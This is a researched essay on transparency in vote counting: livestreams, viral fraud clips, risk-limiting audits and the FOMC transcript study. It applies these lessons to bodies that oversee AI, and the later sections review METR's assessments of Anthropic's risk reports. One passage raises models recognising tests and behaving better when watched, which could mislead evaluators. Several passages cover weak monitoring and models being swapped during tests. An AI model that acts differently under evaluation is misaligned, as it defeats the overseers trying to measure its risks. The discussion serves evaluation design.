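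Election specialists had warned about these limits in ACE Project's *Use of Cameras/Webcams in Polling Stations as Confidence Building Measures* (2014). Cameras can catch someone pushing a handful of ballots into a box but cannot reveal that a voter list is false. In Ukraine, much of the counting took place out of view or was filmed too poorly to be useful. Opposition parties in some countries could not get the tapes. One contributor, Ronan McDermott, thought a camera with no recording and nobody watching might be worse than no camera, because it creates "the illusion of monitoring".

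### How footage becomes a fraud claim

Where most counts are honest, the greater danger is that viewers will see fraud that isn't there. Such claims usually develop in five steps. A worker does something routine that looks odd to an outsider. Someone cuts a short clip that leaves out what happened before and after, then alleges a specific crime in the caption. A prominent person or a popular account promotes it. Finally, officials explain what happened, often too late to reach most of the people who saw the clip. Three American cases followed this path, though none exactly.

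In October 2020, Yahoo Finance streamed the ballot canvass in Montgomery County, Maryland, where election judges check ballots before scanning them. One judge opened a ballot, looked around and wrote on it. A 32-second clip of this appeared on YouTube on 21 October, according to Lead Stories' *Election judge in Maryland marking on a ballot in a Yahoo livestream* (2020). One version, titled as voter fraud caught live by the message board 4chan, had nearly 100,000 views when PolitiFact published *No, video doesn’t show voter fraud, Maryland election officials say*. 4chan users took the camera's abrupt pan away from the scene as further proof.

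The county replied the same day. The Montgomery County Board of Elections' *Statement on Video of the Canvass Process* (2020) explained that scanners can read only dark marks, so workers go over faint ones with a black pen. The full video shows many other workers also using pens. MyMCMedia reported that the board's attorney found no misconduct, but the board still changed its rules so that a judge could darken a ballot only while a judge from another party watched. The accusation was false, but it drew attention to a step that needed a better safeguard.

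The best-known American case involved security-camera footage rather than a livestream. It came from State Farm Arena in Atlanta, where Fulton County counted postal ballots on election night in 2020. On 3 December, Donald Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani showed the footage to Georgia legislators, and the Trump campaign circulated television coverage of the hearing. The clip, which lasted about 90 seconds, was used to accuse workers of sending the observers away, pulling suitcases of ballots from under a table and counting them illegally (McCarthy, 2020, *No, Georgia election workers didn’t kick out observers and illegally count ‘suitcases’*).

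State investigators watched the full recording, which ran for hours. According to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Report of Investigation* (2023), an election worker named Ruby Freeman put a ballot box under a table at 10:29 p.m., while journalists were still in the room. Most of the staff left at 10:34, and the journalists and observers left at 10:46. A manager then arrived and took a phone call at 10:58. He and the election director both said that the director told him to keep counting. At 11:03 the remaining workers took out the boxes, which were ordinary ballot containers and not "suitcases", and went back to scanning.

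But the workers had given the observers the false impression that counting was over for the night. Two Republican observers said a woman had called out that work was stopping. They later told investigators that nobody had ordered them to leave, but they had reasonably assumed the count was over. If the manager had called them back before the scanning resumed, Giuliani would have had much less to support his claims.

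Georgia officials publicly rejected the claim the next day, but the state's election board did not close the case until 20 June 2023, more than two and a half years after the election. The Georgia Secretary of State's *State Election Board Clears Fulton County “Ballot Suitcase” Investigation* (2023) reported that state and federal agents had found no evidence of fraud. A hand count of every ballot and a machine recount had also found no sign of it.

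By then Freeman and her daughter Shaye Moss, who had supervised the count, had suffered badly. Five days after the hearing, Freeman told investigators that she had received more than 500 emails, texts and other messages. Strangers were sending pizzas to her house and questioning her neighbours. Someone had set up a fake Instagram account in her name with a confession on it. One America News Network, which had repeated the accusations, settled the two women's lawsuit and broadcast a retraction. Their defamation suit against Giuliani was still in court when the board closed its case.

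In the third case, a recording was misrepresented seven months after it was streamed. Arizona law requires counties to stream their counting rooms around the clock during elections. In October 2022, Maricopa County's stream showed workers putting new memory cards into counting machines, as they do before every election. The following May, social media users presented the recording as new evidence that officials were breaking into sealed machines, according to *Video Does NOT Show Maricopa Officials Breaking Into Election Machines* (Tereszcuk, 2023). The county replied, "If it was a secret, why did we livestream it?" (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Maricopa County dispels video claiming election workers are 'breaking seals'*).

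The same footage came back before the 2024 election. Check Your Fact's *Does Viral Video Show Maricopa County Workers Deleting 2020 Election Results?* (2024) examined a post claiming that it showed officials deleting results from 2020. Goel (2024) reported in *Old, unrelated video shared as voting machines being 'rigged' in Pennsylvania* that, a few days later, it was circulating as proof of rigged machines in Pennsylvania. The date, 10 October 2022, was visible in the corner throughout, and DFRAC used it to trace the clip in *Video from 2022 falsely linked with ongoing US Presidential Elections* (2024). A date stamp makes a false claim easy to disprove but doesn't stop people from sharing it.

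A quick denial is not enough. Maryland officials answered the same day and Georgia officials by the next, yet the Georgia claim did far more damage. The obvious difference is that the president's campaign promoted the Georgia claim. This fits the experiment by Lyons and Workman, in which an odd fact had no measurable effect on confidence until a politician attached an accusation to it.

The footage also helped clear the people it had harmed. Republican observers had already described the evening at State Farm Arena in affidavits before Giuliani showed the video. Without a recording, the inquiry would have depended much more on the observers' memories and the workers' denials. The full recording showed who was in the room at each minute and where the boxes had been. In Maryland, the full recording showed that the judge had done the same as everyone else. A body that stops recording because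 it fears misleading clips also loses the best evidence for defending its staff.

### Whether streaming a count raises confidence

Nobody appears to have run a randomised test of a vote-count livestream in a democracy. The closest randomised evidence comes from Gaudette and colleagues' tests of short official videos, summarised in MIT Election Lab's *Can informational videos increase trust in elections* (2024). Unlike a raw stream, those videos explain what viewers are seeing and leave out the dull or confusing parts. Faikina's survey was also randomised, but it took place in a country without free elections and tested an announcement about cameras rather than a livestream.

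ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, said in its *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) that streaming the count "contributed to public confidence" in Bulgaria's April election. This was the judgement of experienced international observers rather than a measurement of public confidence.

An earlier Bulgarian election shows why higher confidence isn't always the right goal. In October 2024, the party Velichie missed entering parliament by 21 votes. Bulgarian National Radio's *63 polling stations did not have required CCTV coverage* reported gaps in the video at 63 of the 11,626 stations that should have had it. Some of the members of parliament who challenged the election complained about faulty or missing recordings. According to the Constitutional Court of Bulgaria's *Decision No. 1* (2025), the media broadcast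 alleged violations in the counting of Velichie's votes as soon as election day ended.

Court experts examined ballots from 2,204 polling stations and found discrepancies in the number of valid votes at almost half of them, according to Bulgarian National Radio's *Constitutional Court orders recount of ballots*. A recount put Velichie into parliament. People who lost confidence in the original result because of the broadcasts were right to do so, but determining who had won required examining the paper ballots.

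Viral cases cannot show how streaming affects confidence overall. They get attention only because they caused trouble, while the thousands of hours of uneventful counting don't get fact-checked. Some of the accusations would have circulated even without footage. To estimate the overall effect, researchers would need to know how many people a stream reassures and by how much, as well as how many see a hostile clip.

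In a made-up example that shows how much depends on these numbers, 30% of voters know about a stream that raises their confidence by 0.05 standard deviations, and 10% see a clip that lowers theirs by 0.15, about the effect of the four fraud tweets that Berlinski and colleagues tested. Averaged over all voters, the gain (0.30 × 0.05) and the loss (0.10 × 0.15) are both 0.015, so they cancel out. The stream raises confidence overall if the clip reaches only 5% of voters and lowers it if the clip reaches 20%. A clip could reach that many. The Dispatch's *Do Viral Videos Show Poll Workers Filling Out Empty Ballots?* reported more than 10 million Facebook views for clips from a single Pennsylvania county's stream. Somebody had cropped one of those clips to remove the observers from both parties, who were standing within six feet of the worker.

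### How people behave when the public is watching

A livestream may change how an institution works even if it doesn't change public opinion. O'Neill feared that people who know their words will become public will hide their real reasons. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that the harm goes further, because experts often act on reasons that only other experts can follow. If they have to justify each decision to the public, they can invent a simpler reason, as O'Neill feared, or avoid any action they can't explain simply, which involves no lying but makes them worse at their jobs.

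Nguyen's clearest example is Charity Navigator, a website that rates charities for donors. It long relied on one main measure, the share of income that a charity spends on running itself. Specialists knew the measure was poor, but donors used it because it was easy to understand and seemed a sensible test of waste. Charities competed to score well by cutting staff and other internal costs, sometimes until they could no longer work effectively.

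Something similar could happen to an AI evaluator on camera. Experienced testers sometimes drop the planned questions to spend an hour following up a model answer that seems slightly strange, usually without finding anything. A tester who expects hostile viewers to call that hour a waste of public money may keep to the script and miss the most worrying behaviour.

Nguyen doesn't want to abolish transparency, because experts who work unseen can be biased, careless or corrupt. Scrutiny does the most good when the people being watched are likely to be corrupt and the viewers are careful and well-intentioned, and the most harm when skilled, honest people face ignorant or hostile viewers. Nguyen considers information aimed at other experts less intrusive than information aimed at the public. AI evaluators depend on companies for access, which is a reason to watch them closely, but a public stream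 would attract the hostile viewers Nguyen describes. Qualified observers could better tell whether a tester was following a good hunch or going easy on a company.

The best measurement of how exposure changes expert discussion comes from the US central bank. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s, and its members believed staff erased the tapes afterwards. In October 1993 Alan Greenspan, the chairman, revealed that the archives held full transcripts. The bank soon agreed to publish them all, with a five-year delay for later meetings. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) uses the transcripts to compare how the same people spoke when they thought their words were private and when they knew their words would become public.

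Hansen and colleagues studied the 19 members serving at the time of the change, comparing the four years before it with the four years after. In the part of the meeting where members debated interest rates, each of them spoke about 30% more words and cited 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members were giving longer prepared speeches and conversing less. Greenspan had warned Congress in 1993 that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

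The economy also changed in those years, and the bank began to edit the transcripts lightly, which could have removed some short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer members with more experienced ones, who had less need to prove themselves. In the opening discussion of the economy, which members prepare for, the newer ones used more figures and covered more topics after the change than their experienced colleagues did. In the later debate, they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less of the language associated with dissent. They seem to have prepared more, but also become more cautious about disagreeing.

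On balance, Hansen and colleagues think the extra preparation mattered at least as much as the caution. After the change, the topics newer members raised had more influence on what others, particularly Greenspan, discussed, which suggests their remarks contained more useful information. But more influence on a discussion doesn't prove that decisions improved. The five-year delay also makes the study an imperfect guide to livestreams. If expecting publication five years later changed how people spoke, live broadcasting could plausibly change it more.

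Discussion can also move off camera, just as fraud did in Russia. Bulgaria's election commission streamed its sessions in 2022, but ODIHR noted that the commission often cut the sound during substantive discussions or held them in closed working meetings. Viewers could watch the sessions without learning how the commission reached its decisions.

### What an AI oversight body should stream

Live video suits events that viewers can follow and whose participants expect an audience. It is a poor choice for work that needs expert judgement or free discussion.

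| Event | Live video | Archive | Commentary | Staff protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hearing | Yes, except for evidence that would help an attacker | Full recording, transcript and exhibits | Who each witness is and what is in dispute | Senior staff speak, and witnesses at risk testify off camera |
| Vote on findings | Yes | Recording, draft report, final report and dissents | Each member's reasons | Names of voting members only |
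| Test run | No | Private logs and screen recordings, open to approved observers | A public demonstration with harmless questions | Testers' names go only to observers |
| Investigators' deliberations | No | Private minutes, with a fixed date for release | A written account of the main disagreements | No names beside remarks by junior staff |

The case for livestreaming is strongest for hearings. Witnesses already prepare for them, so the Federal Reserve study suggests that an audience may improve their testimony. Viewers can also learn from a hearing, for example by seeing a company's safety chief fail to answer a simple question. When the evidence concerns a flaw that the company hasn't yet fixed, the review body should close that part of the hearing, announce why, and publish the recording of it once the danger has passed.

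A public vote lets people see how each member voted on a finding, but it can easily become a performance if the members have settled everything beforehand in private. To prevent this, a body could publish the draft report several days before the vote and a marked-up copy of the final version afterwards. Each member would explain their vote on camera, and members who disagreed could publish a dissent. If a body reaches every decision unanimously and within a few minutes, viewers should suspect that the real discussion happened in private.

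Streaming test runs would tell the public very little. Many tests send thousands of questions to a model automatically, so viewers would see people watching a progress bar. Streaming could also expose secret questions and dangerous answers, and it would provide material for false claims, because good testing can look alarming. For example, an evaluator may switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it could do without them, then ask it how to spread a disease. A ten-second clip of that could be presented as government scientists disabling a safety system and planning an epidemic.

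For test runs, a complete private record is more useful than public video. It should cover every test on the published list, so that staff cannot confine careless work to unrecorded tests. Approved observers should be able to choose which recordings to inspect. The public could watch a live demonstration of the method with harmless questions, as long as the body says plainly that the demonstration is not evidence that the real tests were sound.

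Investigators also need somewhere to suggest an explanation and then abandon it. If they expect a half-formed theory to be quoted in a lawsuit, they may keep it to themselves. Delaying release would reduce this problem without removing it, as the committee in Washington showed. A five-year delay is also too long for AI, because the company will have replaced the model several times by then. A better compromise is to publish the main disagreements with the final report and release the minutes after perhaps two years. Two years is a guess, and an oversight body should be willing to change it if investigators stop disagreeing on the record.

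#### Keeping the recording

The archive matters more than the live broadcast because a false claim can appear long after the event. In 2025 India's Election Commission told officials to destroy polling-station footage after 45 days unless somebody had challenged the result in court. It was worried about "malicious narratives", according to NDTV's *Destroy CCTV Footage Of Process After 45 Days*. The opposition leader Rahul Gandhi accused the commission of "erasing evidence", while the commission said that releasing footage could expose voters to harassment, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *Rahul Gandhi accuses Election Commission of 'erasing evidence'* (2025). The Wire reported that the commission has since told the Delhi High Court that footage held by the city's seven district election officers no longer exists.

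The privacy concern is serious, but deleting recordings is a bad defence against misleading clips. The Maricopa footage was about seven months old when the accusation appeared. Under a 45-day rule, the county might already have destroyed the full recording, while anyone who had saved a clip would still have had it. An AI oversight body should keep complete recordings of its hearings and votes for at least as long as anyone relies on the findings. It should publish a hash of each file, as it would for its test questions, and let people download the recordings. The Russian observers could prove what happened in 2018 only because they had made their own copies.

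#### Explaining what viewers see

The Carter Center (2023), an American nonprofit that monitors elections, advises that livestreams of vote counts show signs identifying the equipment and the stage of the count, large enough to read on screen. An AI oversight body can put similar labels in the picture, giving the date, the event and where to find the full recording. Labels near the middle of the frame are harder to crop out than a stamp in the corner.

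A presenter should explain unusual steps before they happen. At a hearing, the presenter might say that the chair is about to cut the sound for ten minutes because a witness will describe an unfixed flaw. A fixed camera is better than one that follows the action, since viewers in the Maryland case read a sudden camera movement as a cover-up. The body should have someone on duty who can quickly find the full passage and publish it next to any misleading clip. The State Farm investigators' minute-by-minute timeline would have been far more useful in December 2020 than in March 2023.

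#### Protecting the people on screen

Freeman was a temporary worker doing what her managers had told her to. An oversight body should put the people responsible for its decisions on camera and keep junior staff off it where it can. It should give its observers everyone's names so they can still trace mistakes. Before the first broadcast, it needs a plan for threats that includes a named person to call, legal help, and a promise that a senior official will publicly defend staff who followed the rules.

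These protections also have to cover rooms the body never streams, because any recording can leak or become evidence. The footage that ruined Freeman's life for a time came from a security camera.

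## Audits and test results that outsiders can check

Someone watching a livestreamed vote count can see whether the workers look careful, but not whether the total is right. To check the total, an outsider needs evidence that the election office cannot quietly change, such as the paper ballots. The outsider also needs a way to compare the total with that evidence that could show the office was wrong.

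The best-developed check of this kind is the risk-limiting audit. It compares randomly drawn paper ballots with the official count and has a fixed maximum chance of confirming a wrong result. Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audits in 2017.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

The most efficient version is the ballot-comparison audit, in which officials can match each paper ballot to the machine's record of it. It has four steps:

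1. Officials list where every batch of paper ballots is stored and hand over a file showing how the machines read each ballot.
2. They roll dice in public and put the digits into a published formula that picks the ballots to check. Nobody could have known the selection when officials handed over the file.
3. Teams fetch those ballots, read them by eye and compare each one with its machine record.
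4. If the records match closely enough, the audit stops. If not, the teams draw more ballots and may end up counting all of them by hand, in which case the hand count replaces the machine result.

Suppose 100,000 people vote, and the machines count 51,000 votes for A and 49,000 for B. If A did not win, machine errors must have created the whole 2,000-vote lead. Each ballot for B that is miscounted as a vote for A adds two votes to the lead, so at least 1,000 ballots, or 1% of the total, must be wrong. The chance that a random sample of *n* ballots includes none of them is at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 ballots.

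The usual formula asks for slightly more:

*n* = ln(*α*) ÷ ln(1 − *m* ÷ 2*γ*)

Here *α* is the risk limit, *m* is the margin as a share of all ballots, and *γ* is a safety factor, usually 1.03905, that lets the audit tolerate a few errors without a full hand count. With a 5% risk limit and a 2% margin, *n* is 309.8, so the audit needs 310 ballots if it finds no discrepancies. Mark Lindeman and Philip Stark's *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (2012) gives a shortcut for a 10% risk limit, dividing 4.8 by the margin. For the same 2% margin, the shortcut gives 240 ballots and the full formula gives 239.

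Errors make the audit longer. The teams have to check about 68 more ballots if a machine read a blank ballot as a vote for A, and about 340 more if it read a vote for B as a vote for A. Closer races also need larger samples, about 3,100 ballots for a margin of 0.2%. The number of voters hardly affects the sample size, so 310 ballots would also be enough for a state with ten million voters and a 2% margin.

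The 5% is the largest chance that a wrong result would pass the audit, not the chance that the announced result is wrong. A correct result always passes, because even a full hand count would confirm it. Someone who thought it 70% likely that the right candidate had won should therefore raise that to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.05), or about 98%. This audit is much more informative than any of the checks in the earlier Bayes examples.

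This guarantee depends on the paper ballots being complete and genuine. If someone removed ballots from storage or added fake ones before the count, the audit would confirm a result based on the altered ballots. It also doesn't check whether everyone who voted was eligible.

### Georgia's hand count and Arizona's review

Georgia audited its presidential race in November 2020. Joe Biden led by about 0.3 percentage points, and the state's equipment did not let officials match individual ballots to machine records. Auditing such a close race without those matches requires an enormous sample, so the counties counted all of the roughly five million ballots by hand. They found nearly 6,000 ballots that four counties had left out of the first count. Adding these cut Biden's lead by more than a thousand votes, but he still won.

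Georgia's auditors found mistakes and published them, which is good evidence that they would have found larger ones. Stark, who invented risk-limiting audits, still objected to calling this audit one. His objection was that most Georgians who voted in person used touchscreens that print the ballot, and a hand count cannot show whether a machine printed the choice the voter made.

The Arizona review the following year was much more of a spectacle. Republicans in the state senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a Florida cybersecurity company with no experience of election audits, to recount Maricopa County's 2.1 million ballots. Its chief executive had shared claims that the election had been stolen from Trump. Cameras streamed the count from an arena in Phoenix, where workers examined the ballot paper partly to test a rumour that fake ballots had come from Asia. Observers from the secretary of state's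 office reported that the counting rules kept changing.

In September 2021 the company reported 99 more votes for Biden and 261 fewer for Trump than the official count. A team that changes its rules as it goes could have arrived at many different totals, so this close match doesn't show that the method was sound. The report also listed thousands of ballots as suspicious, and the county rejected almost all of those claims. Trump still said the review had proved fraud.

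Little direct evidence shows how either count affected public opinion. Bergeron-Boutin, Clayton and colleagues report in *Communicating with Voters to Build Trust in the U.S. Election System* that, as evidence against the fraud claims accumulated, the share of Republicans who said they had "solid evidence" that Biden was not the legitimate winner fell from 54% to 33%. The share who had "suspicion only" doubled from 15% to 30%. Georgia's hand count was part of the evidence against fraud, but nobody can separate its effect from that of court rulings, other audits and the passage of time. In a 2023 survey, 36% of Republicans accepted Biden as the rightful winner. The evidence may have made many doubters less certain without changing their minds.

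### What people look for in an audit

Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023), in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, used survey experiments with 2,000 Americans to test which features of an audit matter to people. In one experiment, everybody read that a Democrat had won a presidential election. Some also read that an audit had confirmed the winner, and some of these were told that it had found a difference of 0.02% or 1% in the vote count. Reading only that an audit had confirmed the winner had no measurable effect on confidence that the right candidate had won. Adding either figure raised that confidence slightly, and by about the same amount.

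In the other experiment, people saw three pairs of imaginary counties and chose the one in each pair whose election results they thought were more reliable. Publicly posting the audit's findings raised a county's chance of being chosen the most, and keeping them secret lowered it the most. People also preferred audits of 10% of ballots to audits of 1%, and outside contractors to election officials as auditors. The number of discrepancies found (0, 10 or 100) made no consistent difference. Jaffe and colleagues conclude that an audit's procedures affect confidence more than its findings do, unless the errors are exceptionally large.

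This is partly sensible, because a hundred miscounted votes need not worry anyone if a sound audit confirms the winner. The result also offers some reassurance to evaluation bodies that are nervous about publishing small mistakes. But respondents did not know the winning margin, so they couldn't tell whether 100 errors were trivial or enough to change the winner of a school board race.

An unsound audit can have every feature people liked, so trust based on those features may be unwarranted. Cyber Ninjas, for example, was an outside contractor that counted all the ballots and published its findings. The share of ballots checked is also a poor guide to an audit's quality. Respondents would probably have preferred an audit that checked 10% of ballots to the one in the worked example, which checks only 0.3%. But in a local race with 1,000 voters and a 1% margin, a 10% sample is 100 ballots,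 far too few to rule out a wrong winner.

Outside contractors appealed to Republicans and independents, but Democrats trusted them less. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this to the Arizona review and a similar one in Wisconsin, where the Republican speaker of the state assembly had hired a former judge. They measured the split only after both reviews, so they cannot be sure of the cause. If they are right, two partisan reviews lowered Democrats' trust in outside contractors in general, including competent ones. The auditors that AI companies are about to hire under the White House accord could damage one another's reputations in the same way.

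Experiments on AI certification have produced mixed results. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that a label showing that an AI system had passed an audit increased their trust in the system and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Twelve interviews suggested that labels eased concerns about privacy more than concerns about how well a system works. In *In Seal We Trust?* (2024), Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues found that seals generally did not affect trust, which rose only when participants trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

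Neither study compared a rigorous certificate with a lax one, so they do not show whether people can tell the two apart. The result about issuers suggests that people would judge by the issuer's reputation instead, which is reasonable only if that reputation reflects how strict the issuer is. The label could include the list of past verdicts proposed earlier for evaluators, in a line such as "We have assessed 40 systems and refused 11," which a lax auditor could match only by lying.

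### Checks that suit AI evaluation

A complete log of an AI test's questions and answers can settle narrow matters, such as whether the model finished a task. But no AI test produces a record that can settle whether a model is dangerous the way paper ballots can settle who won an election. Each check leaves different questions open, so an evaluation body can combine several.

| Check | What it can verify | What it cannot verify |
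|---|---|---|
| Publishing a fingerprint of the test plan beforehand | That nobody rewrote the plan after seeing the results | That the plan was any good |
| A second evaluator repeating a random sample | That the reported scores are accurate | That the tests measure the danger |
| Cleared reviewers reading withheld evidence | That the evidence exists and supports the conclusion, in the reviewers' judgement | Anything a reader can confirm without trusting the reviewers |
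| Publishing disagreements | Which conclusions informed people dispute, and why | Who is right |
| A cryptographic proof of which model answered | That the answers came from the model the company named | That the model is safe |

#### Fixing the plan

The fingerprint is a hash of the whole plan, like the hash of secret test questions described earlier. An evaluator could still cheat by preparing five plans, publishing five hashes and later revealing only the plan that gave the result it wanted. A numbered public register prevents this if the evaluator has to account for every entry. If a file contains only a threshold, such as "50%", an outsider can work it out by hashing every likely threshold until one matches. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it makes such guessing impractical.

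#### Repeating a sample

A second evaluator can check a test result with the same arithmetic as an election audit. Suppose the first evaluator gives a model 500 hacking tasks, reports that the model completed 200, and would have called it dangerous at 250. Bad scoring could make the verdict wrong only if the first evaluator marked at least 50 successes as failures, or one result in ten. In that case, if the second evaluator rescores 29 logs drawn at random, the chance of missing every such error is at most 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. As in an election, the first evaluator must hand over all 500 results before the draw.

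Rescoring logs cannot reveal a faulty set-up, such as broken software that made the model fail tasks it could have done. The second evaluator has to rerun some tests to find such faults. A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a different outcome does not prove there was a mistake. The evaluator should therefore repeat each chosen task many times and compare the success rates.

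Two careful evaluators can also reach the same wrong answer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could mislead both evaluators in the same way. Repeating the test would then make a false result seem more reliable, so the second evaluator should design some tests of its own.

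#### Proving which model answered

A company could let evaluators test one model and release another, or send some questions to a safer model during the test. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a prototype called FlashProve. The provider first commits to a particular model and can then attach a cryptographic proof that this model produced an answer, which others can check without trusting the provider.

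Proving that an answer came from the stated model is expensive. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times, so proving even 1% of the answers would nearly double the computing bill. Random sampling reduces the number of proofs needed. If a company secretly used another model for 5% of its answers, proofs for 60 randomly chosen answers would have about a 95% chance of catching it, as long as the evaluator chose them after receiving all the answers.

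#### Reading what the public cannot

Cleared reviewers have already proved useful at Anthropic. In its public report in August, the company said that the boost AI gave its research was significant but less than twofold. METR read the private version. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's central estimate there was just below two, and that it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

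METR found a similar gap when it reviewed another part of the same report. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Two cases from one report do not establish a general rule, but they are reason enough not to assume that unpublished evidence is as favourable as published evidence.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark every conclusion that draws on non-public evidence, which lets readers discount those conclusions and keep the rest.

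#### Publishing the argument

Anthropic's February report argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) accepted this conclusion but judged the report's evidence for it inadequate. METR agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had the report.

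METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", an error that can matter in a small survey. After Anthropic planned changes to its report, METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended that people read the original. If METR had published only the update, readers would not have known how much an outsider had needed to correct.

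### How to weigh a conclusion that readers cannot check

METR's two main reports on Anthropic this autumn both contain conclusions that readers cannot verify, for nearly opposite reasons.

METR's October report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed Anthropic's argument that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and its feedback led to only minor changes. However, METR worked entirely from Anthropic's internal report, so it could test the company's reasoning but not the underlying facts. A reader who sees "no redactions" might take the review for a fuller check than it was.

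METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

That last admission should limit how much weight readers give to METR's agreement. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the risk is low, and expects METR to agree with Anthropic 90% of the time if the risk is low and 60% if it isn't. METR's agreement should raise the reader's estimate only to about 78% (0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.18)). METR's criticisms are more informative, because an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has little reason to invent them. The conclusion that the risk is low will also go out of date, because more capable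 models would remove the main reason for it.

METR had much better evidence for the November report, on whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, but could not publish most of what it found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the assessment, which took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

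METR published evidence that Anthropic's combined score on many benchmarks had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included other companies' models, the estimate was 1.4. All these figures are above 1, so the published evidence supports the claim that progress has sped up, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that progress is "twice as fast".

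METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Readers have much less evidence for checking this guess, because the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Researchers can finish each experiment much sooner and still wait weeks for a training run, so overall progress may speed up by less than their own work does.

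For the part that rests on hidden evidence, a reader has to decide how far to trust METR. Imagine evidence strong enough to take an impartial person who saw it from 50% to 95% sure of a conclusion. A reader who cannot see it should allow for some chance, *d*, that the evaluator would have announced the same conclusion whatever the evidence showed. The reader's belief should then rise only to

(0.95 + 0.05 × *d*) ÷ (1 + *d*)

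The answer is 87% if *d* is 10%, and 74% if *d* is 30%. However strong the hidden evidence is, the reader's confidence is limited by their trust in the people who saw it.

There are good reasons to keep *d* low in this case. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and it publicly criticised the wording of the company's August estimate. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

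Bot Mutiny notes METR's warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also dropped a planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. This is not evidence of a bad answer, but it leaves the subject unexamined, and the rest of the assessment gives no reason for reassurance about it.

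Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details, according to Brinsa. If that is the reason, the need for secrecy should fade as competitors catch up. Anthropic could set a date for releasing the redacted passages and publish a hash of them now. After the release, readers could check METR's judgement against the evidence, though the models would be old by then. Until then, a second group of cleared reviewers, chosen by people who distrust both METR and Anthropic, could read the same material and report whether they agree with METR.

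## Reporting incidents and answering false claims

Auditors check finished results, but after an accident people want answers while the evidence is still coming in, so an incident review body has to decide how much to publish before it has checked anything. Raw reports can come out immediately and are hard to bury, but readers often misunderstand them. Findings are more reliable once investigators have established what happened, but that can take a year or more, and people will rely on rumours in the meantime.

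### How accurate data can mislead

Live vote counts can look like fraud even when every figure is correct. American counties report votes in batches. If a candidate is behind by 50,000 to 60,000 and a city then reports 40,000 ballots, four-fifths of them for that candidate, the candidate moves ahead by 82,000 to 68,000. This appears as a "spike" on a chart of running totals.

On election night in 2022, the businessman Mike Lindell spent hours on a livestream presenting spikes in vote counts as crimes. Venkatagiri, Caulfield and West (2022) examined his examples in *How Real-Time Visualizations of Vote Count ‘Spikes’ Can Lead to Unfounded Allegations*. A jump for the Democratic Senate candidate in Georgia came when DeKalb County, which is large and heavily Democratic, reported its votes. A lopsided first update in Pennsylvania, about 130,000 to 22,000, probably came from postal ballots, which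 many states allow officials to count before the polls close.

Even a prompt correction can look suspicious if nobody labels it as one. One of Lindell's spikes was a real mistake. Someone at Edison Research, which supplies results to news organisations, typed an extra 9 in front of an Illinois candidate's total in one county, which gave her about a million extra votes. The company fixed the error within minutes, but Lindell then presented the drop as more evidence of fraud, because a count of ballots should never go down.

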